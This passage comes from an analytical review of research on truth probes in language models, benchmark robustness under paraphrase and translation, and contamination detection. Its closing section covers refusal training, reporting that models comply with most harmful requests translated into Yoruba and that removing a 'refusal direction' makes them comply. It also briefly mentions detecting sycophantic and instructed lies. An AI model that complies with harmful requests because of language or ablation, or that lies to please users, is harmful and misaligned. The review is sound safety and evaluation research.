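which rises as the text becomes less predictable to the model. They then fitted a straight line to AUC against average perplexity across the original and altered versions of a dataset. Its slope, $\beta$, is near 0 if truth stays equally easy to read and negative if it becomes harder. They call the slope standardised, but an ordinary standardised slope with one predictor lies between −1 and 1, and theirs go down to −5.30. It is safest to compare these numbers only with one another.

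The table gives the slopes for True-False.

| Model | Linear probe | Non-linear probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.00 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.11 | −0.17 | −0.19 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.47 | −0.71 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.49 | −0.45 | −0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.46 | −0.43 | −0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.98 | −1.53 | −0.37 |
| OLMo 7B Base | −0.79 | −1.45 | −0.07 |
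| OLMo 7B Instruct | −0.84 | −1.37 | −0.54 |
| OLMo-2 7B | −0.69 | −0.68 | −0.70 |
| OLMo-2 13B | −0.69 | −0.62 | −0.70 |

For Llama 3.1 8B, all three methods had an AUC of at least 0.96 on the original True-False statements, and the AUC fell as perplexity rose. The non-linear probe's slope on TruthfulQA (−0.46) was similar to its slope on True-False, and its slopes on OpenBookQA (−0.77) and MMLU (−1.76) were steeper. The slope was no flatter when Haller and colleagues kept only the MMLU questions that the model had answered correctly in their original wording, so gaps in the model's knowledge do not explain the fall.

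They conclude that models' knowledge is shallow and depends on how closely a text resembles the training data. They also suggest this helps explain why models lose accuracy on reworded benchmarks. The results for typos, punctuation and word order in the Llama and OLMo models support their conclusion, since a new probe could adapt to the altered text. The Gemma models are an exception. For Gemma 3 4B, no slope differs clearly from zero on any dataset.

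Predictability does not explain the effect of translation, which barely changed perplexity but lowered the AUC more than the perplexity would suggest. Something other than unfamiliar wording must be responsible, such as translation errors or weaker knowledge in French and Spanish.

Negating the statements did not change the AUC of either activation probe, and Haller and colleagues infer that the probes caused the earlier failures on negated statements. This inference is weaker than it looks, because negating a whole dataset flips every label. A probe retrained on the negated statements could score just as well on a model that ignored "not" completely, by reversing its answers. P(True), which has no probe to retrain, did get worse on negated statements. Poulis and colleagues provide better evidence, since their middle-layer probes classified negated statements correctly without having trained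 on any.

The results for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model, are the strongest reason to doubt that the information had disappeared. Its slopes for the non-linear probe were the steepest of all, at −1.53 on True-False and −5.30 on MMLU, but its slopes for P(True) were only −0.37 and −0.92. If the model's answers still distinguish true from false, the model must still contain the information, and the probe is failing to detect it.

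The model might still represent the truth of a reworded statement, but in another layer. Haller and colleagues chose the best of up to six layers using the original statements, then used the same layer for the altered ones. A model may need more layers to make sense of a misspelled sentence. Similarly, Poulis and colleagues found that truth could be read from early layers for simple facts, but only from much later layers for harder statements, which involved arithmetic or counting how many cities on a list are in a given country.

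### What a fixed direction can show

Zolfaghari's *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (May 2026) reported a much sharper fall, but with a different design. For each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion weights, Zolfaghari fine-tuned one copy on correct answers and another on plausible but incorrect ones. A linear probe distinguished the two copies' activations almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.9997. But when Zolfaghari applied the same probe direction, without retraining, to paraphrases of 106 questions, the AUC was between 0.52 and 0.59.

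The direction separates two versions of a model, not true and false statements within one, so its failure is weak evidence about whether a model represents truth. The direction may not even reflect honesty. Zolfaghari also trained pairs of copies on random data unrelated to honesty, and probes could distinguish the copies in each pair with an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00. This signal and the original one lay along largely different directions, but they were not completely separate.

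The paraphrases may not have caused the fall either. For four of the five models, the original probe worked almost perfectly on MMLU questions, whose wording and subjects differ far more from the training questions than a paraphrase does. The AUC also fell by about the same amount whether Zolfaghari replaced words, changed the sentence structure or translated the questions into another language and back. Zolfaghari acknowledges that the retrained copies in the paraphrase test may have been trained with different settings from those in the main experiment, because the original computing environment was lost. Such a mismatch could explain the whole pattern.

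A fixed probe for correctness did much better on light rewording. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained on original answers had an AUC of 0.926 on reworded answers to unseen questions. The rewording put phrases such as "To be precise" in front of the same answer, so the result rules out a probe that depends on how an answer begins, but not one that depends on the words of the answer itself.

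Even without these complications, fixed and retrained probes test different things. A fixed probe tests whether the same direction marks truth in both wordings, as premise 2 requires, while a retrained probe tests whether any direction marks truth in the new wording.

| | New probe succeeds on altered text | New probe fails on altered text |
|---|---|---|
| **Old probe succeeds** | The same direction marks truth in both wordings | The new probe probably had too little data |
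| **Old probe fails** | Truth is still readable, but along another direction | This kind of probe cannot read truth at that layer |

Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on statements about two cities ("Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille") had an AUC of 0.57 on similar statements about five cities, while a probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82. The model had information about whether the five-city statements were true, but the direction learned from the two-city statements did not carry over to them. Success after retraining does not show that the model has a shared representation of truth, since a model that stored facts separately in English and French could pass Haller and colleagues' test in both languages.

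### Other reasons for a failure

If a new probe also fails, the model may not represent truth for statements worded that way, but several less drastic explanations are possible.

| Explanation | How to test it | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| The alteration changed what the statement says | Have fluent readers check it | AUC recovers once they remove the bad items |
| The model misread the text | Ask it to repeat the statement in plain English | It writes a different statement |
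| The probe had too little data | Train it on more altered statements | AUC keeps rising |
| Truth is readable at another layer | Train a probe at every layer | AUC recovers at some layer |
| The model has the concept but did not use it | Ask the model to restate the text and judge it, then probe again | AUC recovers |

Errors in the altered text are easy to underestimate. A single typo can change "atomic number 21" to "atomic number 27", and a poor translation can do the same to a whole sentence. If a share $e$ of the statements in a balanced dataset end up with the wrong label, at random, a probe that would otherwise have an AUC of $A$ will have

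$$A_{\text{observed}}=(1-2e)A+e$$

With $A=0.98$ and one statement in ten mislabelled, the observed AUC is 0.88. Mislabelling one in a hundred would hardly matter. Modern machine translation into French and Spanish is good, so bad translations seem unlikely to explain a large fall in AUC in those languages. Fluent readers could settle this in a day or two.

A shortage of training data is a more serious possibility, particularly for large models. An activation in Llama 3.1 70B has 8,192 numbers, twice as many as in the 8B model, and a probe has to find a direction in that space from a few thousand statements. Poulis and colleagues report that *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, by Liu, Chen and colleagues, found that probes trained on a single task generalized poorly and that training on more than 40 datasets improved them.

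The last row of the table relies on the linguists' distinction between competence and performance. A fluent speaker can mishear a sentence in a noisy room without losing any knowledge of the language. Similarly, a model might have a state for truth that isn't activated when a statement contains typos or is in French. Kripke's Pierre, who does not connect *Londres* with London, has a similar gap. Poulis and colleagues found that the prompt affects what a probe can read. Adding "Is the following correct?" before each statement did not change the model's knowledge, but it substantially changed the truth direction. The added question also helped probes trained on arithmetic separate true statements about cities from false ones. When the training equations had two operations, such as (37 + 15) − 4 = 48, the transfer went from weak to an average AUC of 0.96.

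An appeal to competence can excuse any failure unless it comes with a prediction. Someone who says that a model has the concept but cannot access it from misspelled text should be able to name a change that would give it access, such as correcting the spelling first. If no such change works, the excuse fails. Even if one does, the model still fails requirement (a) of the working definition for misspelled text, because its state for truth does not respond to that text without the change. Similarly, a safety monitor that reads the model's activations on a French message gets no benefit from what the model would represent if someone translated the message.

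### Standards for belief

How much stability a truth representation needs depends on what it is for. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for calling such a representation a belief:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer.
- Coherence: it is logically consistent, works for combinations such as "A and B", and gives the same verdict when someone rephrases a statement.
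- Uniformity: researchers can read it in the same way across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- Use: the model relies on it in deciding what to write.

Each of these requirements is a matter of degree. Invariance under rewording is part of coherence, so Haller and colleagues' results count against coherence to the extent that the representation, and not the probe, is at fault. Coherence alone is too weak, as the detector for "not" shows, and accuracy alone cannot separate truth from common belief unless the test includes popular misconceptions. The use requirement corresponds to premise 5, but Herrmann and Levinstein point out that use is harder to test for beliefs than for grammar. Changing a noun from singular to plural should change the next verb, but the expected effect of changing a belief depends on the model's aims, because honest and deceptive models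 would both benefit from accurate beliefs but would write different things.

Uniformity is an additional requirement, since the working definition does not cover how easily researchers can read a state. Herrmann and Levinstein count a direction that flips between subjects as a failure of uniformity, even if the flip does not impair the model's performance. They defend the requirement on practical grounds, because people want to read a model's beliefs on questions where nobody knows the answer. Whether a representation counts as uniform also depends on the available tools. If researchers could predict which layer holds the verdict on a complicated statement, a representation that moves between layers could still count as uniform.

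In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on Llama-3.3-70B with any one of five types of truth worked well on the other four. They failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, and lies in a setting that reversed the usual expectation of honesty. But a probe trained on all of these domains did well on every one, so the model had a general direction that the narrower probes missed. A model can therefore have a common direction even when a probe trained on one domain transfers poorly to others. The negation results show the same thing on smaller models and a narrower range of cases.

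Uniformity also depends on training. Probes transferred between ordinary truth and sycophantic lies much better in base models, which have only learned to predict text, than in the chat models built from them. *Did you lie?* likewise found that lie detectors improved with more capable models when a prompt asked for the lie, but became much worse when training had instilled the lying.

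## Reworded and translated benchmarks

Haller and colleagues suggested that brittle truth representations help explain why models lose accuracy on reworded benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, used to compare models. Rewording one is also a way to test a model without access to its activations. Someone who knows that the heart pumps blood will say so however the question is phrased. If a model answers the original question correctly but fails a paraphrase, it may have been relying on familiar wording. A pass is harder to interpret, because a model can also pass after memorising the test questions in another language.

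### How much accuracy models lose

In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) tested two open models with 7 billion weights, one from the Mistral family and one from the Qwen family, on about 600 questions from ARC, a multiple-choice benchmark of school science. Each model answered the original questions and then versions reworded by the other model, with the answer options unchanged. Mistral's accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.74 on the easier questions. Accuracy fell by 0.06 or 0.07 for Mistral on the harder questions and for Qwen at both levels. These are net losses, since some wrong answers became right after rewording.

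Those losses don't describe current frontier models, and they may be too high even for small ones. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o paraphrase six multiple-choice benchmarks, including ARC, in three styles. They measured the drop from a model's original accuracy to its accuracy on the worst of the three. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 0.4 percentage points on average. GPT-5 lost 5.7, but it was set to do minimal reasoning before answering. Two open models with 8 billion weights, about the size of Navarro Carranza's, lost 0.0 and 0.6 points.

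Much of the gap between the two studies probably comes from which model wrote the paraphrases. GPT-4o writes much better than a 7-billion-parameter model, and 99.8 per cent of the altered questions that Romanou and colleagues had checked kept all the crucial information. Romanou and colleagues also point out that GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by replacing unusual wording with standardised phrasing that models handle well.

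Typos, split words and similar noise in the same questions lowered scores more than paraphrasing did. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points and GPT-5 lost 9.3. A single type of change altered the ranking of the models in 63 per cent of cases. Claude's answers were nearly invariant under paraphrase but not under misspelling, so anyone who calls them "robust to surface form" would need to specify which changes they mean.

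*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) avoids bad paraphrases by scrambling the text of problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, in 13 ways that a short program can undo, such as reversing the word order or interleaving two problems. The prompt explained the scrambling rule. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were largely unaffected, while the accuracy of open models fell by as much as 54 per cent on average. Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the scrambled prompts, and these refusals count as failures even though they don't measure its mathematical ability. The open models' failures are also ambiguous, because a model has to unscramble the problem before solving it and could fail at either step.

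Perfect invariance is an unfair standard if people don't meet it either. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models on a grading task. Five models scored texts such as chatbot replies and summaries under five wordings of the same instructions, and ten people did similar work with the same wordings. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement across wordings, the people scored 0.80 and the models averaged between 0.34 and 0.47. The models scored 0.89 when one wording was repeated, so random variation explains little of the difference. They were more consistent across wordings (0.69) when the task had a clearer standard, such as whether an answer followed from a given passage. They should be more consistent still on questions with a known answer, which fits the small losses in *Brittlebench*.

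### The same quantity in another notation

Numbers allow an exact test, because 3/4 of a litre and 0.75 litres are the same volume. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) generated 3,600 word problems and rewrote their quantities in equivalent forms, for a total of 8,600 prompts. The rewrites used fractions, percentages, number words, scientific notation and smaller units, such as centimetres for metres. Five open models answered the prompts: the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, two compressed versions of the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral Small 4.

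The systems solved between 96.9 and 99.6 per cent of the problems in standard form. The share they solved in every form tested ranged from 84.8 per cent for Mistral to 98.1 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B. When a system made a mistake on a problem, it nearly always got that problem wrong in some forms and right in others. At most 0.3 per cent of the problems received the same wrong answer in every form.

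An earlier round of scoring marked only 0.5 to 34.7 per cent of answers to the scientific-notation problems correct, mostly because the scoring program accepted "1.494e4" but not "1.494 × 10^4", a rule the prompt never mentioned. After Atta-Duncan corrected for this, the scores rose to between 88.6 and 99.6 per cent. In the larger Qwen systems, most of the remaining failures were answers that reached a length limit.

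Mistral had real trouble with units. It solved only 69.9 per cent of the problems with converted units, and 265 of its 301 errors were wrong by an exact power of ten. In one problem, a carpenter cuts 11 boards, each 330 centimetres long, and the model must give the total length in metres. Mistral worked out 3,630 centimetres, then answered 3,630 metres instead of 36.3. These errors are still weak evidence that its grasp of length depends on notation, because the centimetre version keeps the same quantities but adds a conversion step. The errors were also concentrated in two of the four types of problem with converted units.

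### Losses that come from the paraphrase

Ordinary sentences have no such guarantee of equivalence, so some of the accuracy lost on a reworded benchmark may come from faulty rewording. If a share $e$ of the paraphrases is faulty, and a model's accuracy is $A$ on sound questions and $g$ on faulty ones, the apparent loss is

$$e\,(A-g)$$

A model might be right 90 per cent of the time and have to guess among four options when a question no longer makes sense, so that $g$ is 0.25. If 5 per cent of the paraphrases are faulty, its accuracy appears to fall by about 0.03, and if 10 per cent are faulty, by 0.065. The second figure would account for most of the losses that Navarro Carranza found. That study's automatic checks required only that a paraphrase contain some text, differ from the original and not be much shorter. Manual inspection found paraphrases that had added or dropped information.

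Faulty paraphrases can distort results more on true-or-false questions, because they may reverse the correct answer. When that happens, a careful reader is marked wrong on every faulty item, so $g$ is 0. Thomas and Thomas audited rewordings of logical connectives and found that nearly half were wrong. Removing the wrong ones cut the failure rate for that family from 22 to about 11 per cent.

A published example shows how hard such faults are to spot. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem about the total thickness of four books, in which the third is 5 mm thinner than the second. One rewording turned the problem into a series of questions. Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft, had solved the original but replied to this version that it lacked the necessary information. The printed excerpt of the rewording asks how much thinner the third book is but never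 mentions the 5 mm, so Phi-4's reply was correct if the full rewording also omits it.

Thakur and colleagues used only rewordings that another model had approved. When they changed the models that wrote, approved and scored the rewordings, the ranking of the tested models hardly changed, which supports comparisons between them. The share of questions that a model no longer answered correctly after rewording varied more. It was 46 per cent in the main setup and 34 to 36 per cent in the alternatives. The researchers did not measure agreement with human judges.

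### Steady averages and changing answers

Average accuracy can hide most of the changes that rewording causes. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on original and paraphrased questions from two factual benchmarks and two mathematical ones. People reviewed about 1,250 of the paraphrases and agreed that 92 to 98 per cent, depending on the benchmark, had exactly the same meaning as the originals. Accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 percentage points. Yet for up to 23 per cent of the questions, a model's answer to the original wording was graded differently from the majority of its answers to the paraphrases.

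If a question counts simply as right or wrong, then

$$\text{change in accuracy}=\text{gained}-\text{lost}, \qquad \text{changed verdicts}=\text{gained}+\text{lost}$$

GPT-4o scored 79.2 per cent on both versions of one of the mathematics benchmarks, but the marking changed on 9.7 per cent of the questions. About 5 per cent must have gone from right to wrong, and about as many from wrong to right.

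Gains and losses tend to cancel because a model is unsure of some questions. On a benchmark of 100 questions, for example, a model might always get 70 right, always get 10 wrong, and get the other 20 right on half of all possible wordings. It would score about 80 on any wording. Between any two wordings, though, about 5 of those 20 answers would switch from wrong to right and about 5 from right to wrong. This holds even if one of the two is the original wording, so answers can change without the model having memorised anything.

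The same example shows a problem with testing only questions that a model originally got right, as many studies do. Those 80 questions include about 10 borderline ones on which the original wording happened to suit the model, and the model will get about 5 of those wrong on the next wording. The tester will record losses and no gains, even though the model's overall accuracy hasn't changed.

The highest figures that Faghih and colleagues report also need careful interpretation, because answers to factual questions could receive three verdicts: correct, incorrect or not attempted. The verdict on a small Qwen model's answers changed for 21.8 per cent of one set of factual questions, but the model was correct on only about 1 per cent of them under either measure. Nearly all of those changes must have been between giving a wrong answer and declining to answer. They show that the model's behaviour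 depended on wording, but not that rewording made it lose many correct answers.

Some studies use a stricter score that counts a question only if the model answers every version correctly. Thakur and colleagues found that Phi-4's accuracy on a benchmark of school mathematics fell from 93.4 to 38.2 per cent by this standard. They used about 20 rewordings per question on average, so even a low rate of model errors or faulty rewordings can greatly reduce the score. A model with an independent 95 per cent chance of answering each of 21 versions correctly would get them all right only 34 per cent of the time.

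Guessing also inflates the opposite score, which counts a question as correct if the model gets any version right. MMLU questions have four options, so someone guessing afresh on 21 versions would be right at least once 99.8 per cent of the time. Thakur and colleagues treat success on any version as hidden ability, and all eight of their models reached at least 89 per cent on this score for MMLU.

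Thomas and Thomas controlled for some of these effects by comparing nine models on the same 43 theorems, which every model had judged correctly in the original wording. DeepSeek V3 changed its answer on at least one rewording for 4.7 per cent of the theorems, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 41.9 per cent. In nearly all of these cases, Haiku gave the same wrong verdict when sampled repeatedly, so the wording caused the errors, not chance. Because this weakness affects true theorems that Haiku judges correctly in other wordings, it is evidence of unreliable access to what the model has learned, and memorised wording is only one possible cause.

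### Test questions that leak through translation

If a model's score doesn't fall when questions are reworded, that is also only weak evidence that it hasn't memorised them. Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* by deliberately contaminating two open models. They translated the test questions and answers of three benchmarks into seven languages and trained a separate copy of each model on each translated benchmark, going through the material 36 times. They then tested the copies on the original English questions. The table gives some of the results for LLaMA3-8B, as percentages of correct answers.

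| Test questions in the added training | MMLU | ARC, harder questions | MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8 | 60.8 | 42.0 |
| English originals | 98.0 | 91.6 | 97.8 |
| Spanish translation | 80.6 | 73.3 | 94.0 |
| French translation | 79.2 | 74.9 | 95.1 |
| Chinese translation | 71.1 | 56.2 | 86.6 |
| Korean translation | 68.1 | 46.2 | 81.7 |

The Spanish copy of the model had never trained on the English wording of the MMLU test, yet it kept about half of the advantage that training on the English questions would have given it. Its memory of the test was evidently not tied to Spanish words. This experiment can distinguish one shared record from two separate ones, as in the earlier example of the Welsh bridge. The result favours a shared record inside the model, even though it undermines the benchmark.

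On MathQA, the French copy kept 95 per cent of the advantage, but this may be easier to explain because most of the answer options are numbers, which look the same in French and English. The model could have linked the numbers in a question to the number in the answer. On ARC, training on Chinese or Korean made the English scores worse, which Yao and colleagues attribute to poor translations.

They then tried three existing ways of detecting contamination:

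- The first compares the probability a model gives to the test questions in their published order with the probability of a shuffled order. It flagged only one of the 42 copies trained on translations.
- The second hides one answer option and asks the model to fill it in. The scores were low for every copy, including those trained on the English questions.
- The third measures how much of the list of options a model can reproduce word for word. On MMLU, LLaMA3-8B scored 73 per cent after training on the English questions, 10 per cent with no added training, and between 2 and 5 per cent after training on translations.

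The copies trained on translated answers appeared less contaminated than the untouched model under the third method. All three methods search for memorised wording, but the translated training data contained the content in different words.

Developers usually clean their training data by looking for text that matches benchmark questions, which misses questions reworded in the same language. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for such questions in the data used in the later stages of training Olmo 3, an open model. When they trained models on reworded questions at realistic rates, scores rose about as much as they did with exact copies, or more.

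Such leaks do the most harm to tests in languages other than English. According to *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026), 56 per cent of the entries in its survey of datasets and languages rely on translated content, and 36 per cent of the languages appear in only one dataset. If a model has seen the English original of a language's only dataset, there may be no other evidence of its ability in that language. The survey checks for contamination partly by paraphrasing each question nine times and measuring the drop in accuracy. This can reveal memorised wording, but a model that has memorised the content could still pass.

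### Replacing the wrong options

Yao and colleagues propose a different check, called choice confusion, which replaces the wrong options for each question with correct answers to other questions. For example, a biology question might ask which organ pumps blood around the body and offer the heart, the liver, the kidneys and the lungs. The altered version might offer the heart, Jupiter, 1789 and photosynthesis. Anyone who understands the question will find the new version easier. A model that has only learned that "the heart" is a correct answer may choose wrongly, because it has learned the same about the other three options.

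On MMLU, the untouched LLaMA3-8B improved from 63.8 per cent on the original questions to 90.1 on the altered ones, while the copy trained on a Spanish translation fell from 80.6 to 62.8. The other six translation-trained copies also scored lower on the altered questions. The altered test therefore detected memorised content that the other three methods had missed.

The evidence from MathQA was weaker. The untouched model gained 13.6 points and the copies trained on translations gained between 1.0 and 5.9. But a copy that already scores 95 per cent cannot gain 13 points, and neither could a model that reached the same score without training on translations. On ARC, the German copy gained slightly more than the untouched model, so the method did not flag it. But the German training had raised the English score by only 0.3 points, so there was little inflation to detect.

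The check can also produce false positives. Yao and colleagues applied it to well-known models and suggested that Phi-2 may have been contaminated with MMLU, because its score rose by only 1.2 points. But the two scores were 23.8 and 25.0 per cent, about what random guessing would produce with four options. A contaminated model should score suspiciously high on the original test, so Phi-2 more likely failed to answer in the expected format.

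A further weakness is that choice confusion only works when a model has memorised correct answers without linking them to their questions. If a model has learned to connect the question about blood with "the heart", seeing "Jupiter" among the options won't mislead it. The 36 rounds of training may have made this unlinked memorisation unusually common. A model that had met a translated test only once or twice might remember fewer answers but match them to their questions more reliably.

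### Agreement between languages as a warning sign

If translated test questions create a shared record, a contaminated model might give unusually consistent answers across languages. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, tested this with four small open models. They trained each on English material together with none, 10 per cent, half or all of an Arabic translation of the MMLU test. Two detectors designed for English text found little or no contamination. The researchers then asked the MMLU questions in English, Arabic and French and counted how often a model chose the same option in all three. If a model guesses independently each time, its second and third answers each have a one-in-four chance of matching the first, so the expected agreement is $(1/4)^2$, or 0.0625.

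| Model | English accuracy, no Arabic to full Arabic | Agreement, no Arabic | Agreement, half | Agreement, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.577 to 0.690 | 0.239 | 0.310 | 0.305 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.553 to 0.581 | 0.090 | 0.799 | 0.490 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.332 to 0.431 | 0.176 | 0.526 | 0.345 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.220 to 0.284 | 0.274 | 0.723 | 0.851 |

English accuracy rose with exposure in all four models, and agreement was higher in every exposed model than in its clean version. Qwen's English accuracy barely rose, but a tester who looked only at invariance would have concluded that Arabic test questions had greatly improved its concepts.

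Agreement is nevertheless a poor measure of how much a model has memorised. Mistral had the largest gain in accuracy but the smallest rise in agreement. Wrong answers also count towards agreement, and Gemma's results suggest that they made up most of its total. Gemma chose the same option in all three languages for 85 per cent of the questions but answered only 28 per cent correctly in English. Unless its accuracy differed greatly between the two measurements, its matching answers were wrong on more than half of the questions. A model that always chose option B would have similar results, with perfect agreement and an accuracy of about 25 per cent. Its agreement would be the excessive invariance of a feature stuck at one value rather than a sign of memorisation.

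Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't prove contamination, and that models trained on more Arabic questions also had more training overall. Their figure for the clean Qwen model is also noisy, with an average of 0.090 and a standard deviation of 0.117. A control group trained on the same amount of unrelated Arabic text would show how much of the rise comes from memorised questions. Even then, a model that simply knew the answers would also agree across languages. A more informative measure would compare agreement on correct answers to the suspect questions with agreement on correct answers to new questions of similar difficulty.

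### Remembering an answer and working it out

Translation and paraphrase can help distinguish memory of a problem's wording from memory of its content, but not memory of its content from the ability to work out the answer. Suppose a problem asks how many rolls a baker has left after making 12 trays of 8 and selling 70. The answer is 26 in any wording or language. A model that remembers the problem from a French worksheet will produce that answer, as will one that multiplies and subtracts. Both are about equally likely to pass a translation test, so the likelihood ratio between the two explanations is close to 1, and adding more languages will not help distinguish them.

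Changing the content can distinguish them. If the baker sells 65 rolls instead, the answer becomes 31, but a model that relies on memory is likely to repeat 26. This applies a near-miss control to a whole problem. The table shows what three idealised models would do.

| Test | Remembers the wording | Remembers the content | Works out the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword or translate the problem | Fails | Passes | Passes |
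| Change a number | Gives the old answer | Gives the old answer | Gives the new answer |
| Remove a fact the problem needs | Gives the old answer | Gives the old answer | Points out that the fact is missing |
| Ask a new problem | Fails | Fails | Passes |

For some factual questions, it hardly matters whether a model remembered the answer or worked it out. A model that learned the year a bridge opened from a translated test question does know that year. But the question no longer works as a sample of everything the model might know about bridges, which is how the benchmark treats it. In mathematics or programming, the score is supposed to measure reasoning, and the test fails to do that when the model remembers the answer.

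*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) takes school mathematics problems in several languages that a model can solve without writing out any reasoning, and makes two versions of each. One version changes exactly one number, so the answer should change, and the other is a paraphrase, so the answer should stay the same. The procedure skips years, fractions and numbers such as "3rd" because changing them could easily produce nonsense. Requiring a model to pass on both versions tests invariance and discrimination together.

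Two frontier models of early 2026 scored the same on a published benchmark but differed widely when its inputs were changed. In April, *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) asked models to predict what 684 short programs would do, first with the benchmark's inputs and then with ten new inputs for each program. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 99.1 per cent on the published inputs. With the new inputs, the paper's measure of robustness showed a change of −19.5 for GPT-5.2 and +0.25 for Gemini 3 Pro.

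Gemini's result makes it unlikely that the new inputs were much harder. GPT-5.2 may have done worse because it had memorised the published answers, or because it is weak at tracing programs under unusual conditions. When an input made a program fail with an error, GPT-5.2 named the right error only 14.8 per cent of the time, compared with 48.6 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro.

Golikov and colleagues raise a related objection to changing the numbers in mathematics problems. If a model then fails, it may have reasoned correctly but made an arithmetic mistake. The wrong answer often helps show whether this happened. An answer of 26 to the second baker problem was probably recalled from the first, whereas 32 looks like a subtraction error.

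A model may pass a changed-number test because it has memorised a recipe such as "multiply the first two numbers and subtract the third". Changing the premises tests for this. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) expands 100 school problems into 4,473 tests, some of which keep the original meaning and some of which have no valid answer. The stronger of the four models tested handled changes of surface form well. A correct response to an unanswerable question has to refuse or say what is wrong, which a model following a fixed recipe would not do.

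Thomas and Thomas ran a comparable test on theorems. For each of 50 true theorems they wrote a false version with one subtle edit, such as dropping a condition or extending the claim to numbers for which it fails. A model that had memorised the theorem as true would probably accept the edited version. With true and false statements weighted equally, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 93.2 per cent of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 89.3 per cent. Haiku often rejected a true theorem after a harmless rewording, but it was good at noticing edits that made a theorem false. Memorisation would produce the opposite pattern, although a tendency to answer "false" when unsure could explain part of the result.

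New questions seem the safest choice if they are new in more than wording or detail. Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on reworded test items also raised scores on other questions from the same benchmark, which the models had not seen in any form. Training on texts about similar topics did not have this effect. The gains did not extend to related benchmarks meant to measure the same ability, so the models had apparently learned something about how that particular benchmark works. Contamination from one half of a benchmark could therefore still raise scores on a half held back as "new", and testers would do better to use questions from an independent source.

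## Refusals across languages and phrasings

Developers teach language models to refuse harmful requests by training them on examples, most of them in English. A model trained this way may have learned to recognise harm, or it may have learned surface features of the examples, such as their vocabulary and phrasing. In the second case, it could comply with a harmful request written in Tajik.

A model's response to a translated harmful request doesn't by itself show whether the model represents the harm in that language. It might refuse a request in Tajik because it refuses almost everything in Tajik. If it answers, it may have failed to represent the harm, represented it without refusing, or misunderstood the request. Distinguishing these explanations requires evidence about how the model responds to harmless requests in the same language and about its internal states.

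### English training and other languages

In 2024 Xiaochen Li, Zheng-Xin Yong and Stephen Bach found that training on English examples alone also reduced toxic output in other languages. The training must have changed something that the languages share, whether a concept of toxicity or an English pivot. But avoiding toxic text differs from refusing a request, because the model doesn't have to judge what someone is asking for. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) reported that refusals carried over between languages better than between grammatical tenses, and suggested that models represent a concept similarly in different languages but need distinct representations for different tenses.

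Later work found that refusals carry over unevenly between languages. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, gave three open models 572 harmful requests in English and in machine translations into 13 other languages. The models complied with 0.4 to 9.6 per cent of the requests in English and 57 to 83 per cent in Yoruba. In each of the other 12 languages, they complied with at most 30 per cent. The models had evidently learned something that works in Thai and Arabic as well as English. But their developers may have included safety examples in some of those languages, so this success may not all be due to transfer from English.

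### A shared direction for refusal

Wang and colleagues looked for what the languages share by computing a refusal direction for each one. For language $\ell$ it is

$$\mathbf{r}_\ell=\bar{\mathbf{h}}_\ell^{\,\text{harmful}}-\bar{\mathbf{h}}_\ell^{\,\text{harmless}}$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ is the model's average activation on a set of requests, at a chosen layer and position. Andy Arditi and colleagues had shown in 2024 that the English direction influences behaviour. Adding it makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model comply with harmful ones.

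The refusal directions were roughly parallel across languages. Adding the English direction cut Gemma 2's compliance with harmful requests to zero in most languages, and from 58 to 28 per cent in Yoruba. Removing a direction computed from German, Chinese or Thai raised compliance in all the other languages. This is strong evidence for premise 5, since the models use a shared state when they refuse.

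It is weaker evidence about what that state represents. The harmful requests came from safety benchmarks and the harmless ones from a collection of everyday instructions, so the two sets differ in topic and tone as well as harmfulness. A direction for "sounds like a crime" could be just as parallel across languages, and a model could refuse on that basis without distinguishing a burglar's question about locks from a locksmith's.

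### Languages in which the model rarely refuses

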